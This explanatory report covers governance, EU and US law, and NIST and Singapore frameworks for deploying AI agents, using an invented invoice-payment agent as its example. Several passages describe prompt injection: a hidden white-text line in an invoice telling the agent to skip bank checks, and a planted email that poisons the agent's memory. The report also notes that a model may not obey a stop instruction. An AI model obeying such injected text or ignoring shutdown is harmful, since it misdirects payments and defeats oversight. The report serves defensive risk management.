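# Governance and audit requirements for deploying AI agents under risk-management frameworks

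## What AI agents are and who must answer for them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions through software tools. A chatbot can explain an overdue bill, while an agent can look the bill up, check it and pay it. Organisations already use agents to write code, serve customers and handle office work. Because agents act on an organisation's behalf, lawmakers, supervisors and customers want evidence that the organisation knows which agents it is running, has limited and tested them, and can reconstruct what they did. Much of this work follows a risk-management framework, a structured and usually voluntary set of goals for finding, measuring and handling risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used one for AI.

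The law has no settled definition of an agent. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven legal and policy texts and concluded that existing laws mostly cover agents through broader terms such as "AI system". Technical descriptions are more alike. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also finds no consensus, but says agents commonly have some independence in planning, deciding and acting over multiple steps towards a user's goal. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives a more mechanical definition, in which an agent typically consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding", the ordinary software that equips the model with tools.

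The "super intelligence" in that title is a new name for artificial intelligence. Executive Order 14434, signed on 29 September 2026, directs US executive agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in non-statutory documents. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term the US Code's existing definition of artificial intelligence. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

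### How an agent works

IMDA breaks an agent into parts. The model, usually a large language model, interprets the input and produces a plan. Instructions in ordinary language set out the agent's role and limits. Memory stores information from earlier steps or sessions. Tools connect the model to other systems, so it can search a database, write a file or make a transaction. Controls around these parts limit what the agent can do, and logging records what it did.

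In this invented example, a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The invoice agent reads emailed invoices, matches them to purchase orders and pays amounts of up to 5,000 euros without human involvement. Larger amounts go to an employee. The agent makes 40,000 payments a year, or about 160 every working day. It uses a hosted model, which runs on the model provider's servers. Its three tools are the mailbox, the purchase-order database and the payment system.

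When an invoice for 1,840 euros arrives by email, the scaffolding combines the standing instructions, a description of the three tools and the email into one block of text and sends it to the model. The model returns structured text requesting the purchase order that the invoice cites. The scaffolding runs that query, adds the result to the block of text and sends everything back. If the order and the invoice match, the model requests a payment of 1,840 euros to a certain account. The scaffolding passes the request to the payment system, which makes the payment, and returns the confirmation to the model, which reports the task as finished. This loop of planning, acting and reading the result distinguishes an agent from a system that answers once and stops.

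The model itself only produces text, and the scaffolding around it turns that text into a payment, so a model's sophistication is a poor guide to an agent's risk. Osmond and Jego point out that a state-of-the-art model used only to generate text has no agency, whereas a smaller, older one becomes highly agentic once someone puts it in a loop with write access to a database. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, similarly tells its examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

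Two properties matter more, which IMDA calls action-space and autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions allow it to do. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide for itself how to reach the goal. It depends on how detailed the instructions are and how closely people are involved, from approving every action to only checking the records afterwards. The invoice agent has a small action-space, but one of its three tools moves money. It is relatively autonomous, since a person steps in only above a fixed amount.

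### Why rules written for outputs fit agents badly

Many existing rules assume a system that produces an output for someone else to use. The definitions that Osmond and Jego quote from the EU AI Act, the OECD and NIST all describe a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A credit score is the typical case. A bank can measure how often the scores are wrong on a set of past loans, and a loan officer can overrule any individual score. Agents differ from such systems in three ways.

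An agent's actions take effect at once. IMDA lists making payments among the irreversible actions that may call for human approval, and warns that agents can work too fast for overseers to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. Small error rates also add up. If the invoice agent got one payment in a thousand wrong, the company would make 40 wrong payments a year, worth up to 200,000 euros. Each step of the loop also builds on the last, so an order number misread at the lookup stage leads to a false match and then to a payment.

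An agent's behaviour also depends on what it reads. Anyone who knows the company's invoice address can send text to the model, which receives it in the same block as the company's own instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, where someone hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its operator's wishes. A fraudster might add a line in white letters to an attached invoice, saying that the supplier has changed its bank account and that the agent should skip the usual check. A test on several thousand honest invoices gives the company little information about how the agent would handle that one.

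Changes made by outside suppliers may also alter what the invoice agent does, even if nobody at the company has touched it. The model provider can replace the hosted model with a newer version, and the database vendor can change the format of its results. The OCC's existing principles for managing the risk of bank models apply only to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it issued a separate framework for the rest in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the old principles may still be instructive, but a bank may adapt how often and how independently it checks a system to how quickly the system changes, how unpredictable it is and how much it relies on continuously updated third-party models.

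Osmond and Jego take the argument much further. The EU AI Act relies on a system's "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but they argue that an agent generates its own path to a goal, so its developer can foresee none of the intermediate steps. They add that conventional testing, which compares a fixed output with a known answer, cannot reliably validate such a system.

This seems too strong, and the paper itself supplies part of the answer. The UK's data protection regulator worries about agents whose purposes are too wide, and the paper replies that an agent is strictly bound by its prompt and its tools. It is right about the tools. Nobody can list in advance every sequence of calls the invoice agent might make, but its set of possible actions is short and knowable. It cannot delete customer records, because it has no tool that reaches them, and a 5,000-euro limit inside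 the payment system holds whatever text the model produces. The prompt is a weaker boundary, and IMDA cautions that safeguards written into it may be bypassed or "forgotten". Assessing an agent therefore depends less on tests of the model's accuracy than assessing a credit score did, and more on evidence about permissions and records.

### Who holds which evidence

That evidence is scattered. IMDA describes a value chain that runs from model developers through platform, tool and system providers to the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work) and then to end users. For the invoice agent, the chain consists of four parties, plus the people affected.

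| Party | Part in the invoice agent | Evidence it typically holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Runs the hosted model | Safety-test results for the model, dates and contents of model updates |
| Agent builder | Writes the instructions and scaffolding, connects the tools | Design documents, version history, tests of the whole agent |
| Tool supplier | Supplies the mailbox, database or payment service | Its own log of each call, access settings, known security flaws |
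| Deployer | The company that pays its bills through the agent | Purchase orders, permissions granted, human approvals, payment records, complaints |
| Affected person | A supplier waiting for payment, or someone whose details appear on an invoice | The original invoice, correspondence, a bank statement |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A company that builds the invoice agent in-house on a hosted model is both builder and deployer, while one that buys it ready-made is only the deployer and sees much less of how it works. The EU AI Act sorts organisations mainly into providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it. Osmond and Jego argue that this division does not work for agents. Their example is a deployer that takes a freely available model, wraps it in an execution loop and connects it to a live database. The deployer has then created the capacity to act that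 makes the system risky, and in their view the Act does not make clear who is liable for the consequences.

IMDA's guidance is more practical, though not legally binding. It says deployers "remain accountable" for what their agents do, however many suppliers are involved. The deployer therefore has to answer for the whole agent while holding only part of the evidence. For example, a company whose agent makes payments can show which payments went out, but may not know whether the model changed the week before. IMDA advises deployers to address this in contracts and at the time of purchase. They should ask suppliers to disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data, and look for technical features such as a separate identity for each agent and a log of every tool call. If a supplier cannot offer these, the deployer can choose another, build its own agent, or give the agent less to do.

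Organisations also need to divide responsibility internally, or each team will assume that another has it. IMDA describes how the professional services firm PwC Singapore did this for an agentic system that drafts sections of internal reports. A named owner of the use case remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring that human oversight is in place. A technology risk team advises on controls, the development team builds the system and watches for changes in the underlying model, and staff review the drafts before relying on them.

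The affected person often has the most direct interest in what an agent did, but has the least evidence of it. IMDA's chain ends with the agent's users, so it leaves out a supplier whose money went to a fraudster's account. That supplier may well be the first to notice, because the payment is missing from its bank statement even though the company's records show it as made.

### Law, guidance, frameworks and standards

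The documents that call for this evidence differ in legal force, but people often cite them as if they were equally binding. The EU AI Act is a law, so it binds everyone it covers, and an authority or a court can enforce it.

Supervisory guidance, such as the OCC's framework, explains how a regulator's staff will look at the firms they oversee. The OCC's framework is written for bank examiners, and most of its points describe what a bank "may" or "could" do. Morrison Foerster's lawyers stress that it creates no enforceable requirements, but they also tell banks that it offers insight into what examiners may consider. Ignoring it would therefore break no rule, but it might make a bank's examination more difficult.

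No examiner checks compliance with a voluntary framework such as NIST's or IMDA's. The NIST, NSA and CISA document also describes its ten practices for handling incidents with agents as voluntary. Such a text can still become binding if a customer writes it into a contract, because the supplier then owes that customer compliance.

A certifiable standard is also voluntary, but its requirements are precise enough for an outside body to check one by one, and an organisation must meet them to be certified. The main example in this field is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work.

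### Testing, audit and certification

Assurance means giving other people justified confidence in a claim about a system. It includes three activities that are easy to confuse.

Testing means running the system and observing what happens. The company might send the invoice agent 500 made-up invoices, 50 of them with false bank details, and count how many of those 50 it pays. The result holds for the version tested, with those tools and that kind of invoice. Developers can and usually do test their own work.

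In an audit, someone independent of the work assesses evidence about it against stated criteria. The OCC's framework treats testing and internal audit as separate components. To check the company's rule that a person approves every payment above 5,000 euros, an auditor of the invoice agent might sample such payments from the bank's records and look for the approval behind each one. The auditor may never run the agent. Audits vary considerably in who carries them out and how much the auditor gets to see.

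Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that something meets a standard, normally based on an audit and valid for a limited period. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, assigned responsibilities, and routines for assessing risk and correcting faults. The vendor of the invoice agent could therefore hold a valid certificate even if the certifying body never tested the agent. A buyer who wants to know whether the agent pays the right account still has to ask for the test results and which version of the agent produced them.

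## Finding out which rules apply to a deployment

The rules for an agent depend on where an organisation uses it, what the agent decides, who uses it and in which sector. They also depend on whether the organisation is only a deployer or has become a provider. Taking these questions in order saves work, because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary.

Which rules apply often depends on where the agent's output is used. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which promotes open standards for agents, notes that the EU AI Act can cover a company based elsewhere if someone uses its system's output in the EU. A Canadian company whose agent ranks applicants for a job in Lyon should therefore expect the Act to apply. The rules can also depend on who uses the agent. Article 2 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts people who use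 AI for purely personal purposes, so someone whose agent pays the household bills has no duties as a deployer.

Some sectors have their own rules. A US bank, for example, has to consider its examiners' framework, and public authorities often have duties that companies do not. Data-protection law covers every sector, and it applies to the invoice agent as soon as an invoice names a person.

### What the EU AI Act counts as high-risk

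The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. Apart from outright bans, its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which Article 6 defines in two ways. The first covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as lifts and medical devices. The second, more relevant to most office agents, covers systems whose provider intends them for a use listed in Annex III.

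Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only certain named uses within each area count, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the list as exhaustive. The May 2026 draft is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Even so, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, predicts that supervisory authorities will start from the Commission's reading. It also reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

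Annex III does not list paying suppliers, so the invoice agent falls outside it. The nearest entry is probably the one on assessing creditworthiness, which covers only natural persons (individuals, not companies). The Commission gives a system that assesses companies' credit from their balance sheets as an example of one that is not high-risk.

Now suppose the company keeps the same model and scaffolding but gives the agent new instructions and connects it to a database of job applications. The agent scores each CV and puts the best five candidates at the top of a list. Annex III lists recruitment and selection, so this agent is high-risk, even if a recruiter makes every final decision. The European Commission says human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III, and its examples of high-risk systems include a ranking tool whose recommendations recruiters can override.

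Annex III covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, while a company is largely responsible for its own financial losses. This is why the screening agent falls under Annex III and the invoice agent doesn't, even though the invoice agent seems more dangerous. At 160 payments a day of up to 5,000 euros each, the invoice agent could misdirect up to 800,000 euros a day, while the screening agent moves no money. A company that finds its agent outside Annex III therefore still knows little about how carefully it needs to control the agent.

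Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* warns developers that their agent is "probably high-risk". This is fair for agents like its examples, such as those that filter CVs or score credit applications, but wrong as a general statement about agents.

Small extensions can still make an agent high-risk. If the company also let the invoice agent compare suppliers' bids, the European Commission would not treat it as high-risk merely because some bidders are self-employed, but it would if the agent in effect evaluated the self-employed person instead of the bid. AAIF advises teams to review the classification whenever they change an agent's purpose, data access, tools or affected users.

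The rules that apply under the Act also depend on the agent's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a vendor presents its agent as suitable for almost any office task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's advertisements show the agent sorting CVs.

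### The exception for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class even though its use is on the list. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
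- it prepares for an assessment that comes later

The European Commission wants these conditions read narrowly. In its recruitment examples, a system that checks lawyers' bar membership numbers against official registers meets them, because it only reports whether each number is confirmed. So does a system that organises CVs into a searchable database. A system that scores the CVs does not meet them, because the score affects who gets an interview.

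The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's reliability or performance at work. An agent that ranks applicants on their CVs will usually be profiling them.

A provider might split a screening agent into modules and argue that each does something trivial, such as extracting text. The European Commission says it would assess the whole configuration, and mentions agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Read as a whole, the draft probably denies the exception to part of an agentic system only where the agent as a whole serves a listed use, though one sentence could be read as denying it to every part of any agentic system.

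The provider decides for itself whether the exception applies, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database before putting it on the market or into service. Authorities can overrule the decision, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. A company buying a recruitment tool can check the database to see whether the tool's vendor relies on the exception.

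### What a deployer has to do

A company that buys a screening agent and uses it as sold is a deployer, with duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

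*Article 26*, the official text on the AI Act Service Desk, requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must also tell applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Public authorities also have registration duties.

The invoice agent's deployer has none of these duties, but Article 4 of the Act still applies to it. As amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the article requires every deployer to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but does not require any specific level of knowledge. Under Article 50, if the invoice agent emails a supplier to query an amount, its provider must have designed it so that the supplier knows it is dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. AAIF notes that this duty does not apply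 to an agent that only communicates with other machines.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

As AAIF points out, a company can be a provider from the start if it builds an agent itself and begins using it under its own name, even if the underlying model came from someone else. Other companies become providers later, sometimes without noticing. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out three ways in which this happens:

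- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A staffing firm that resells a screening agent as its own product would be one example, although the firm and the original provider can divide the duties differently by contract.
- The company substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk.
- The company changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. A company that bought the invoice agent ready-made and then used it to rank applicants would be in this position.

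The new provider takes over all provider duties, including risk management, technical documentation and the conformity assessment required before use. The original provider must normally help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have to do this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

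A vendor that consistently excludes high-risk uses therefore keeps its product out of the high-risk class and does not have to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. The customer who repurposes the invoice agent for hiring then has a provider's duties but may be unable to get the documents needed to meet them. If the vendor had sold the product as an agent for any office task, hiring would arguably have been part of its intended purpose, and the customer might have remained a deployer. Buyers should keep a copy of the sales material as well as the contract.

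Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the suppliers of its model, tools or services on the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Article 25 resolves more of Osmond and Jego's objection to the split between providers and deployers than they acknowledge, at least for high-risk uses, because it makes the company that creates the high-risk use responsible for it. For agents outside Annex III, like the invoice agent, the Act leaves the division of responsibility largely to contracts and general liability law.

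### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans on prohibited practices |
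| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules, including the Article 50 transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Many web pages, including one from Help Net Security, still list 2 August 2026 as the date the rules for Annex III systems take effect. The Help Net Security page was correct when it was published, because the EU had not yet adopted the postponement. The transparency duties still apply from that date, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirms, so the delay may not cover all the duties of a company whose agent talks to customers.

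High-risk systems already on the market before the rules apply generally don't have to meet them unless their design changes significantly. This exemption may not last long for agents, since providers often alter them. When CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) appeared in June, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the related question of what counts as a substantial modification.

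### State and federal rules in the United States

The best-known US state laws on advanced AI apply to companies that develop the models, not to ordinary deployers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold, and Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. A manufacturer that runs its invoice agent on a hosted model has no duties under these laws, though the company that trained the model may have many.

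The California and New York laws both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. California allows 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours.

SB 53 indirectly helps deployers by requiring developers to publish a report with each new frontier model that states the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The company with the invoice agent can check the report for restrictions on using the model for financial transactions, and can compare the date of a new report with its own record of model changes.

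These documents were not written to address the company's main question. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, so a developer could comply fully without testing whether its model would accept a forged invoice. Incident reports go to the authorities, not to customers, so a deployer that wants to hear about a fault in the model within three days has to put that in its contract.

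Colorado's 2024 AI Act required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. It would again have covered the screening agent but not the invoice agent. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and efforts to rewrite it continued. An employer hiring in Colorado should check the current statute, since descriptions of the 2024 version may no longer be accurate.

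Federal agencies have their own rules. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) reports that memo M-25-21, from the White House budget office, replaced the earlier M-24-10 on 3 April 2025. The paper was written in October 2026 and mentions no later replacement. The memo requires agencies to test, assess and monitor "high-impact" AI, broadly meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It binds the agencies themselves, so it affects a company selling them an agent mainly through the purchase contract.

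### Singapore's code for agents

IMDA's 2026 framework covers what these laws leave out, because it was written for agents and applies to any organisation that deploys them, whatever the use. Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit an agent's risks before launch, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help end users act responsibly. The EU Act imposes hardly any duties for the invoice agent, but under IMDA's approach the agent's power to make irreversible payments is itself a reason for tighter limits and human approval. The framework is voluntary even in Singapore, so a European company can adopt it simply because it describes the company's problem better than the Act does.

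### How voluntary rules come to bind

Contracts are the surest way to make a voluntary framework binding, but their wording is usually the weak point. A promise that an agent is "aligned with" the NIST framework is hard to breach because the framework describes outcomes but doesn't set a threshold for meeting them. Customers can easily check a more specific promise, such as 30 days' notice before the model changes. Most contracts are private, so nobody knows how common either kind of clause is.

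Public procurement works similarly, but one buyer's requirements can affect a whole market. A supplier that wants to sell to US agencies has to provide the evidence those agencies need to comply with M-25-21. These requirements are often published, so they are easier to document than those in private contracts. However, a rule for agencies shows only what they should ask for, not what they accept in practice.

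Legislators can also reward the use of a voluntary standard. Under the EU AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to the relevant harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU publishes in its Official Journal. This presumption has had little effect so far. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of these standards had appeared, on quality management.

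A Texas AI law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it finds a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a comparable framework. Colorado's 2024 act contained a similar defence. Provisions like these are the best evidence that a voluntary framework can change the outcome of a legal case, but they apply only to claims under those statutes.

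Outside such statutes, the usual test is whether the organisation took reasonable care, meaning that it did what a sensible organisation would have done in its position. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The case involved a few hundred dollars and a chatbot that took no actions, and the decision did not depend on any AI framework. A lawyer for a defrauded supplier could still use IMDA's or NIST's guidance to argue that the company should have known better.

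Following common practice may not be enough to avoid liability either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court found tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, even though most tug operators did not carry radios. Courts have decided too few cases about AI agents for anyone to know how much weight they will give to any framework.

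Insurance is the route with the weakest evidence. An insurer can ask about human approvals or security testing before it covers an agent, and a company that answers falsely may lose its cover. But insurers rarely publish how they price these risks, and little public evidence shows that following a particular framework lowers premiums. A company should ask its insurer whether the policy covers a payment that an agent made on a fraudster's instructions, and get the answer in writing.

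## Working through the NIST AI Risk Management Framework for an agent

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023. It applies to any AI system in any sector, including the invoice agent. Its central part, the Core, has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Roughly, a company assigns responsibility for its AI, works out what could go wrong, tests for it and decides what to do. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides these functions into 72 subcategories, most of them a single sentence describing something that should be true of the organisation. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests ways to achieve them.

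NIST expects most users of the framework to start with Govern and continue to Map, but they may take the functions in any order and apply all or some of the subcategories. NIST also states that the actions in the Core are not a checklist.

### Govern

Govern 1.6 begins "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". For the invoice agent, this means an entry in a company-wide register that lists the agent's purpose, its model and three tools, the 5,000-euro limit and its owner. The register is needed because nobody can limit or switch off an agent they don't know about, and an accounts team may be able to set one up with little more than a subscription and a mailbox password.

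Under Govern 2.3, "Executive leadership of the organization takes responsibility for decisions about risks" from AI. The head of accounts payable might own the agent from day to day, while the finance director signs off on letting it make payments without human involvement. The owner needs the power to stop the agent at once, without first having to persuade the IT department.

Govern 6.2 calls for contingency plans for "failures or incidents in third-party data or AI systems" that are considered high-risk. The organisation decides for itself which ones are high-risk, and the term is unrelated to Annex III of the EU Act. The invoice agent cannot work without its hosted model, so the company would reasonably include the model provider. A two-day outage would leave about 320 invoices unpaid, and the plan should specify who pays the urgent ones by hand and how they get access to the payment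 system.

### Map

Map 1.1 covers the system's purposes, users, legal setting and possible effects on people. The most useful result is a page that states what the agent is and is not for. The invoice agent pays invoices that match an existing purchase order. It does not choose suppliers, compare bids or change anyone's bank details. Listing these exclusions also helps the company notice when a proposed extension could make the agent high-risk under EU law.

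Under Map 5.1, the company should estimate the "Likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", based on sources such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. For payments, the magnitude is fairly easy to estimate, but the likelihood is harder because a new agent has no history. However, the company probably has records of the false and duplicate invoices that its employees paid before it deployed the agent. Those records give it a baseline, which it needs to tell whether the agent has made things better or worse.

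Under Map 1.5, "organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented". Suppose the finance director decides that the company can accept losses of up to 10,000 euros a year from payments to the wrong account. That is two payments of the maximum size out of 40,000, or one in 20,000. The company will later judge its test results against this tolerance, but NIST does not say how to choose it.

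By the end of Map, the company should know enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead at all.

### Measure

The company then has to choose measurements for the harms it has found. For the invoice agent, the result might look like this:

| Harm | Who loses | What the company could measure |
|---|---|---|
| A forged invoice redirects a payment | The company or the real supplier | Share of test invoices with false bank details that the agent pays |
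| The agent pays an invoice twice | The company | Duplicates in tests and in monthly bank records |
| The agent rejects or delays a genuine invoice | The supplier | Days from receipt to payment, and complaints |
| The agent emails one supplier's details to another | The supplier and anyone named on the invoice | Errors in a sample of outgoing emails |

Under Measure 1.1, the company starts with the most serious risks and also records those that "will not – or cannot – be measured". One entry for the invoice agent would be its response to a type of fraud that nobody has tried yet. Without such entries, a later reader might assume that a risk missing from the test results had been ruled out.

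Measure 2.3 calls for performance "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". A vendor may have excellent results on clean English invoices, but these are weak evidence of how well the agent will handle crooked scans in Polish and Portuguese. The company should therefore build its test set from its own past invoices.

Measure 2.6 covers safety. The organisation should show that the system can fail safely and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Here that tolerance is the finance director's 10,000 euros. A test with 500 invoices is far too small to demonstrate an error rate of one in 20,000, so the company cannot show by testing alone that it meets its tolerance. It could add a rule in the payment system that blocks payments to any account not already on the supplier's record. A fraudster might then try to get the record changed, so the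 company would also have to check who can change it.

Two other subcategories involve people outside the project. Under Measure 1.3, independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, take part in regular assessments. Under Measure 3.3, end users and affected communities have a way to report problems and appeal outcomes. For the invoice agent, every payment notice could include a phone number answered by an employee who can see the bank records.

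### Manage

Manage 1.1 requires a decision on whether the system achieves its purpose and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". The finance director might approve a limited launch, with 50 long-standing suppliers and a limit of 500 euros for the first three months.

Under Manage 2.1, the company also considers alternatives that don't use AI. An ordinary program can match invoices in a standard electronic format to purchase orders, and prompt injection doesn't work on it because it doesn't treat invoice text as instructions. If four-fifths of the invoices arrived in that format, the company would need the agent for only 8,000 payments a year. Teams that have already chosen an agent tend to skip this comparison, although it may well reduce the risk more than any later control.

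Manage 2.4 covers mechanisms and responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. The company's shutdown plan should name the people who may switch the agent off and the events that require them to. They should cut off the agent's access to the payment system, which is more reliable than telling the agent to stop, since the model may not follow the instruction. The plan must also cover payments in progress. If the agent is switched off after sending a payment but before recording the confirmation, the invoice will look unpaid, and the employee who takes over may pay it again.

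Deployers also need a plan for restarting an agent. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA list shutting down unwanted activity separately from verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes. The agencies wrote these practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to deployers.

### What the Generative AI Profile added and what is still missing

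NIST wrote the Core before most organisations had used a large language model or an agent. On 26 July 2024 it published a supplement, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). A profile applies the framework's functions and subcategories to a specific setting, application or technology, according to the document's opening (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*).

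The profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions for them under the relevant subcategories. Some of this is directly useful for the invoice agent and more specific than anything in the Core. One of the risks is confabulation, where a model confidently states something false, such as a purchase-order number that doesn't exist. The profile also describes prompt injection through retrieved content, and suggests red-teaming for such attacks under Measure 2.7, on security.

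However, most of the twelve risks concern what a model generates, such as false, hateful or private content. Neither text adequately covers four things that matter for agents.

Tool permissions are the most obvious omission. Map 3.3 covers the "targeted application scope", and Map 4.2 covers risk controls for components, but none of the 72 subcategories mentions what a system is permitted to do in other systems. A company could work through all of them without writing down that the agent's payment credentials also allow it to add new payees.

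The second omission is delegation. If the invoice agent passes difficult invoices to another agent, somebody has to decide whether that agent may also make payments and who is accountable for that agent. Govern 2.1 covers roles and responsibilities, but only for people and teams.

An agent with memory can also act on false information long after receiving it. A fraudster's email in March might say that a supplier will soon change banks. If the agent stores this as a fact, it may act on it in May, when a normal-looking invoice arrives. A test that starts with an empty memory will not find this problem.

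The texts also contain little guidance on irreversible actions. Manage 2.4 covers deactivating a system, which doesn't reverse a payment that has already gone out.

A careful company can still cover these points under the framework's general wording. Permissions, for example, fit reasonably well under Map 4.2. But the company has to think of these points itself, and people use a framework partly to be reminded of things they would otherwise miss.

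### What companies and researchers asked NIST for

In early 2026 NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents and whether its existing frameworks needed extensions for them. It received more than 80 substantive replies in March. Wallsten and Lam (2026) summarised the replies in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank.

The most common position, shared by Amazon, Microsoft and many others, was that NIST should add profiles or other material for agents to its existing frameworks rather than create a separate regime. Trade associations urged NIST to keep the guidance voluntary. ACT, which represents app developers, warned against guidance that would require the resources of the largest cloud companies.

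The replies also largely agreed that prompt injection was the main threat. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others argued that a deployer needs at least one layer of enforcement that sits outside the model and follows fixed rules. Two research organisations cited attacks that adapted to the defences and got through more than 90% of the time. That figure comes from determined attackers and particular defences, so it doesn't predict how often attacks on the invoice agent would succeed. It is still a strong reason to reject "the model will refuse" as a control, as the replies did.

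Other frequent requests were a separate verifiable identity for each agent, narrow permissions, monitoring that can undo an agent's actions, and more human oversight where the stakes are higher. Docusign illustrated the need for oversight with the example of a million-dollar contract renewal that goes through without any checkpoint.

Many of these companies sell what they recommend. Okta, which wants agents to have "first-class digital identities", sells identity products. Wallsten and Lam point out that the company whose design becomes NIST's standard would gain a lasting advantage, and that several companies are promoting their own approach to identity. The call for enforcement outside the model is more convincing because it came from companies with quite different products.

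Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that work between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, well above what today's agents achieve. Paying suppliers is not critical infrastructure, but the range is still useful for comparison. The invoice agent would make 40 errors a year at 99.9% reliability and one every two and a half years at 99.999%.

### What NIST and others have published

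NIST launched its main programme in this area, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, on 17 February 2026. The programme supports industry-led standards, open protocols through which agents can work together, and research into agent security and identity (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). It is a programme of work, so a company cannot comply with it. There is no sign yet of the interoperability profile for agents that was due in late 2026.

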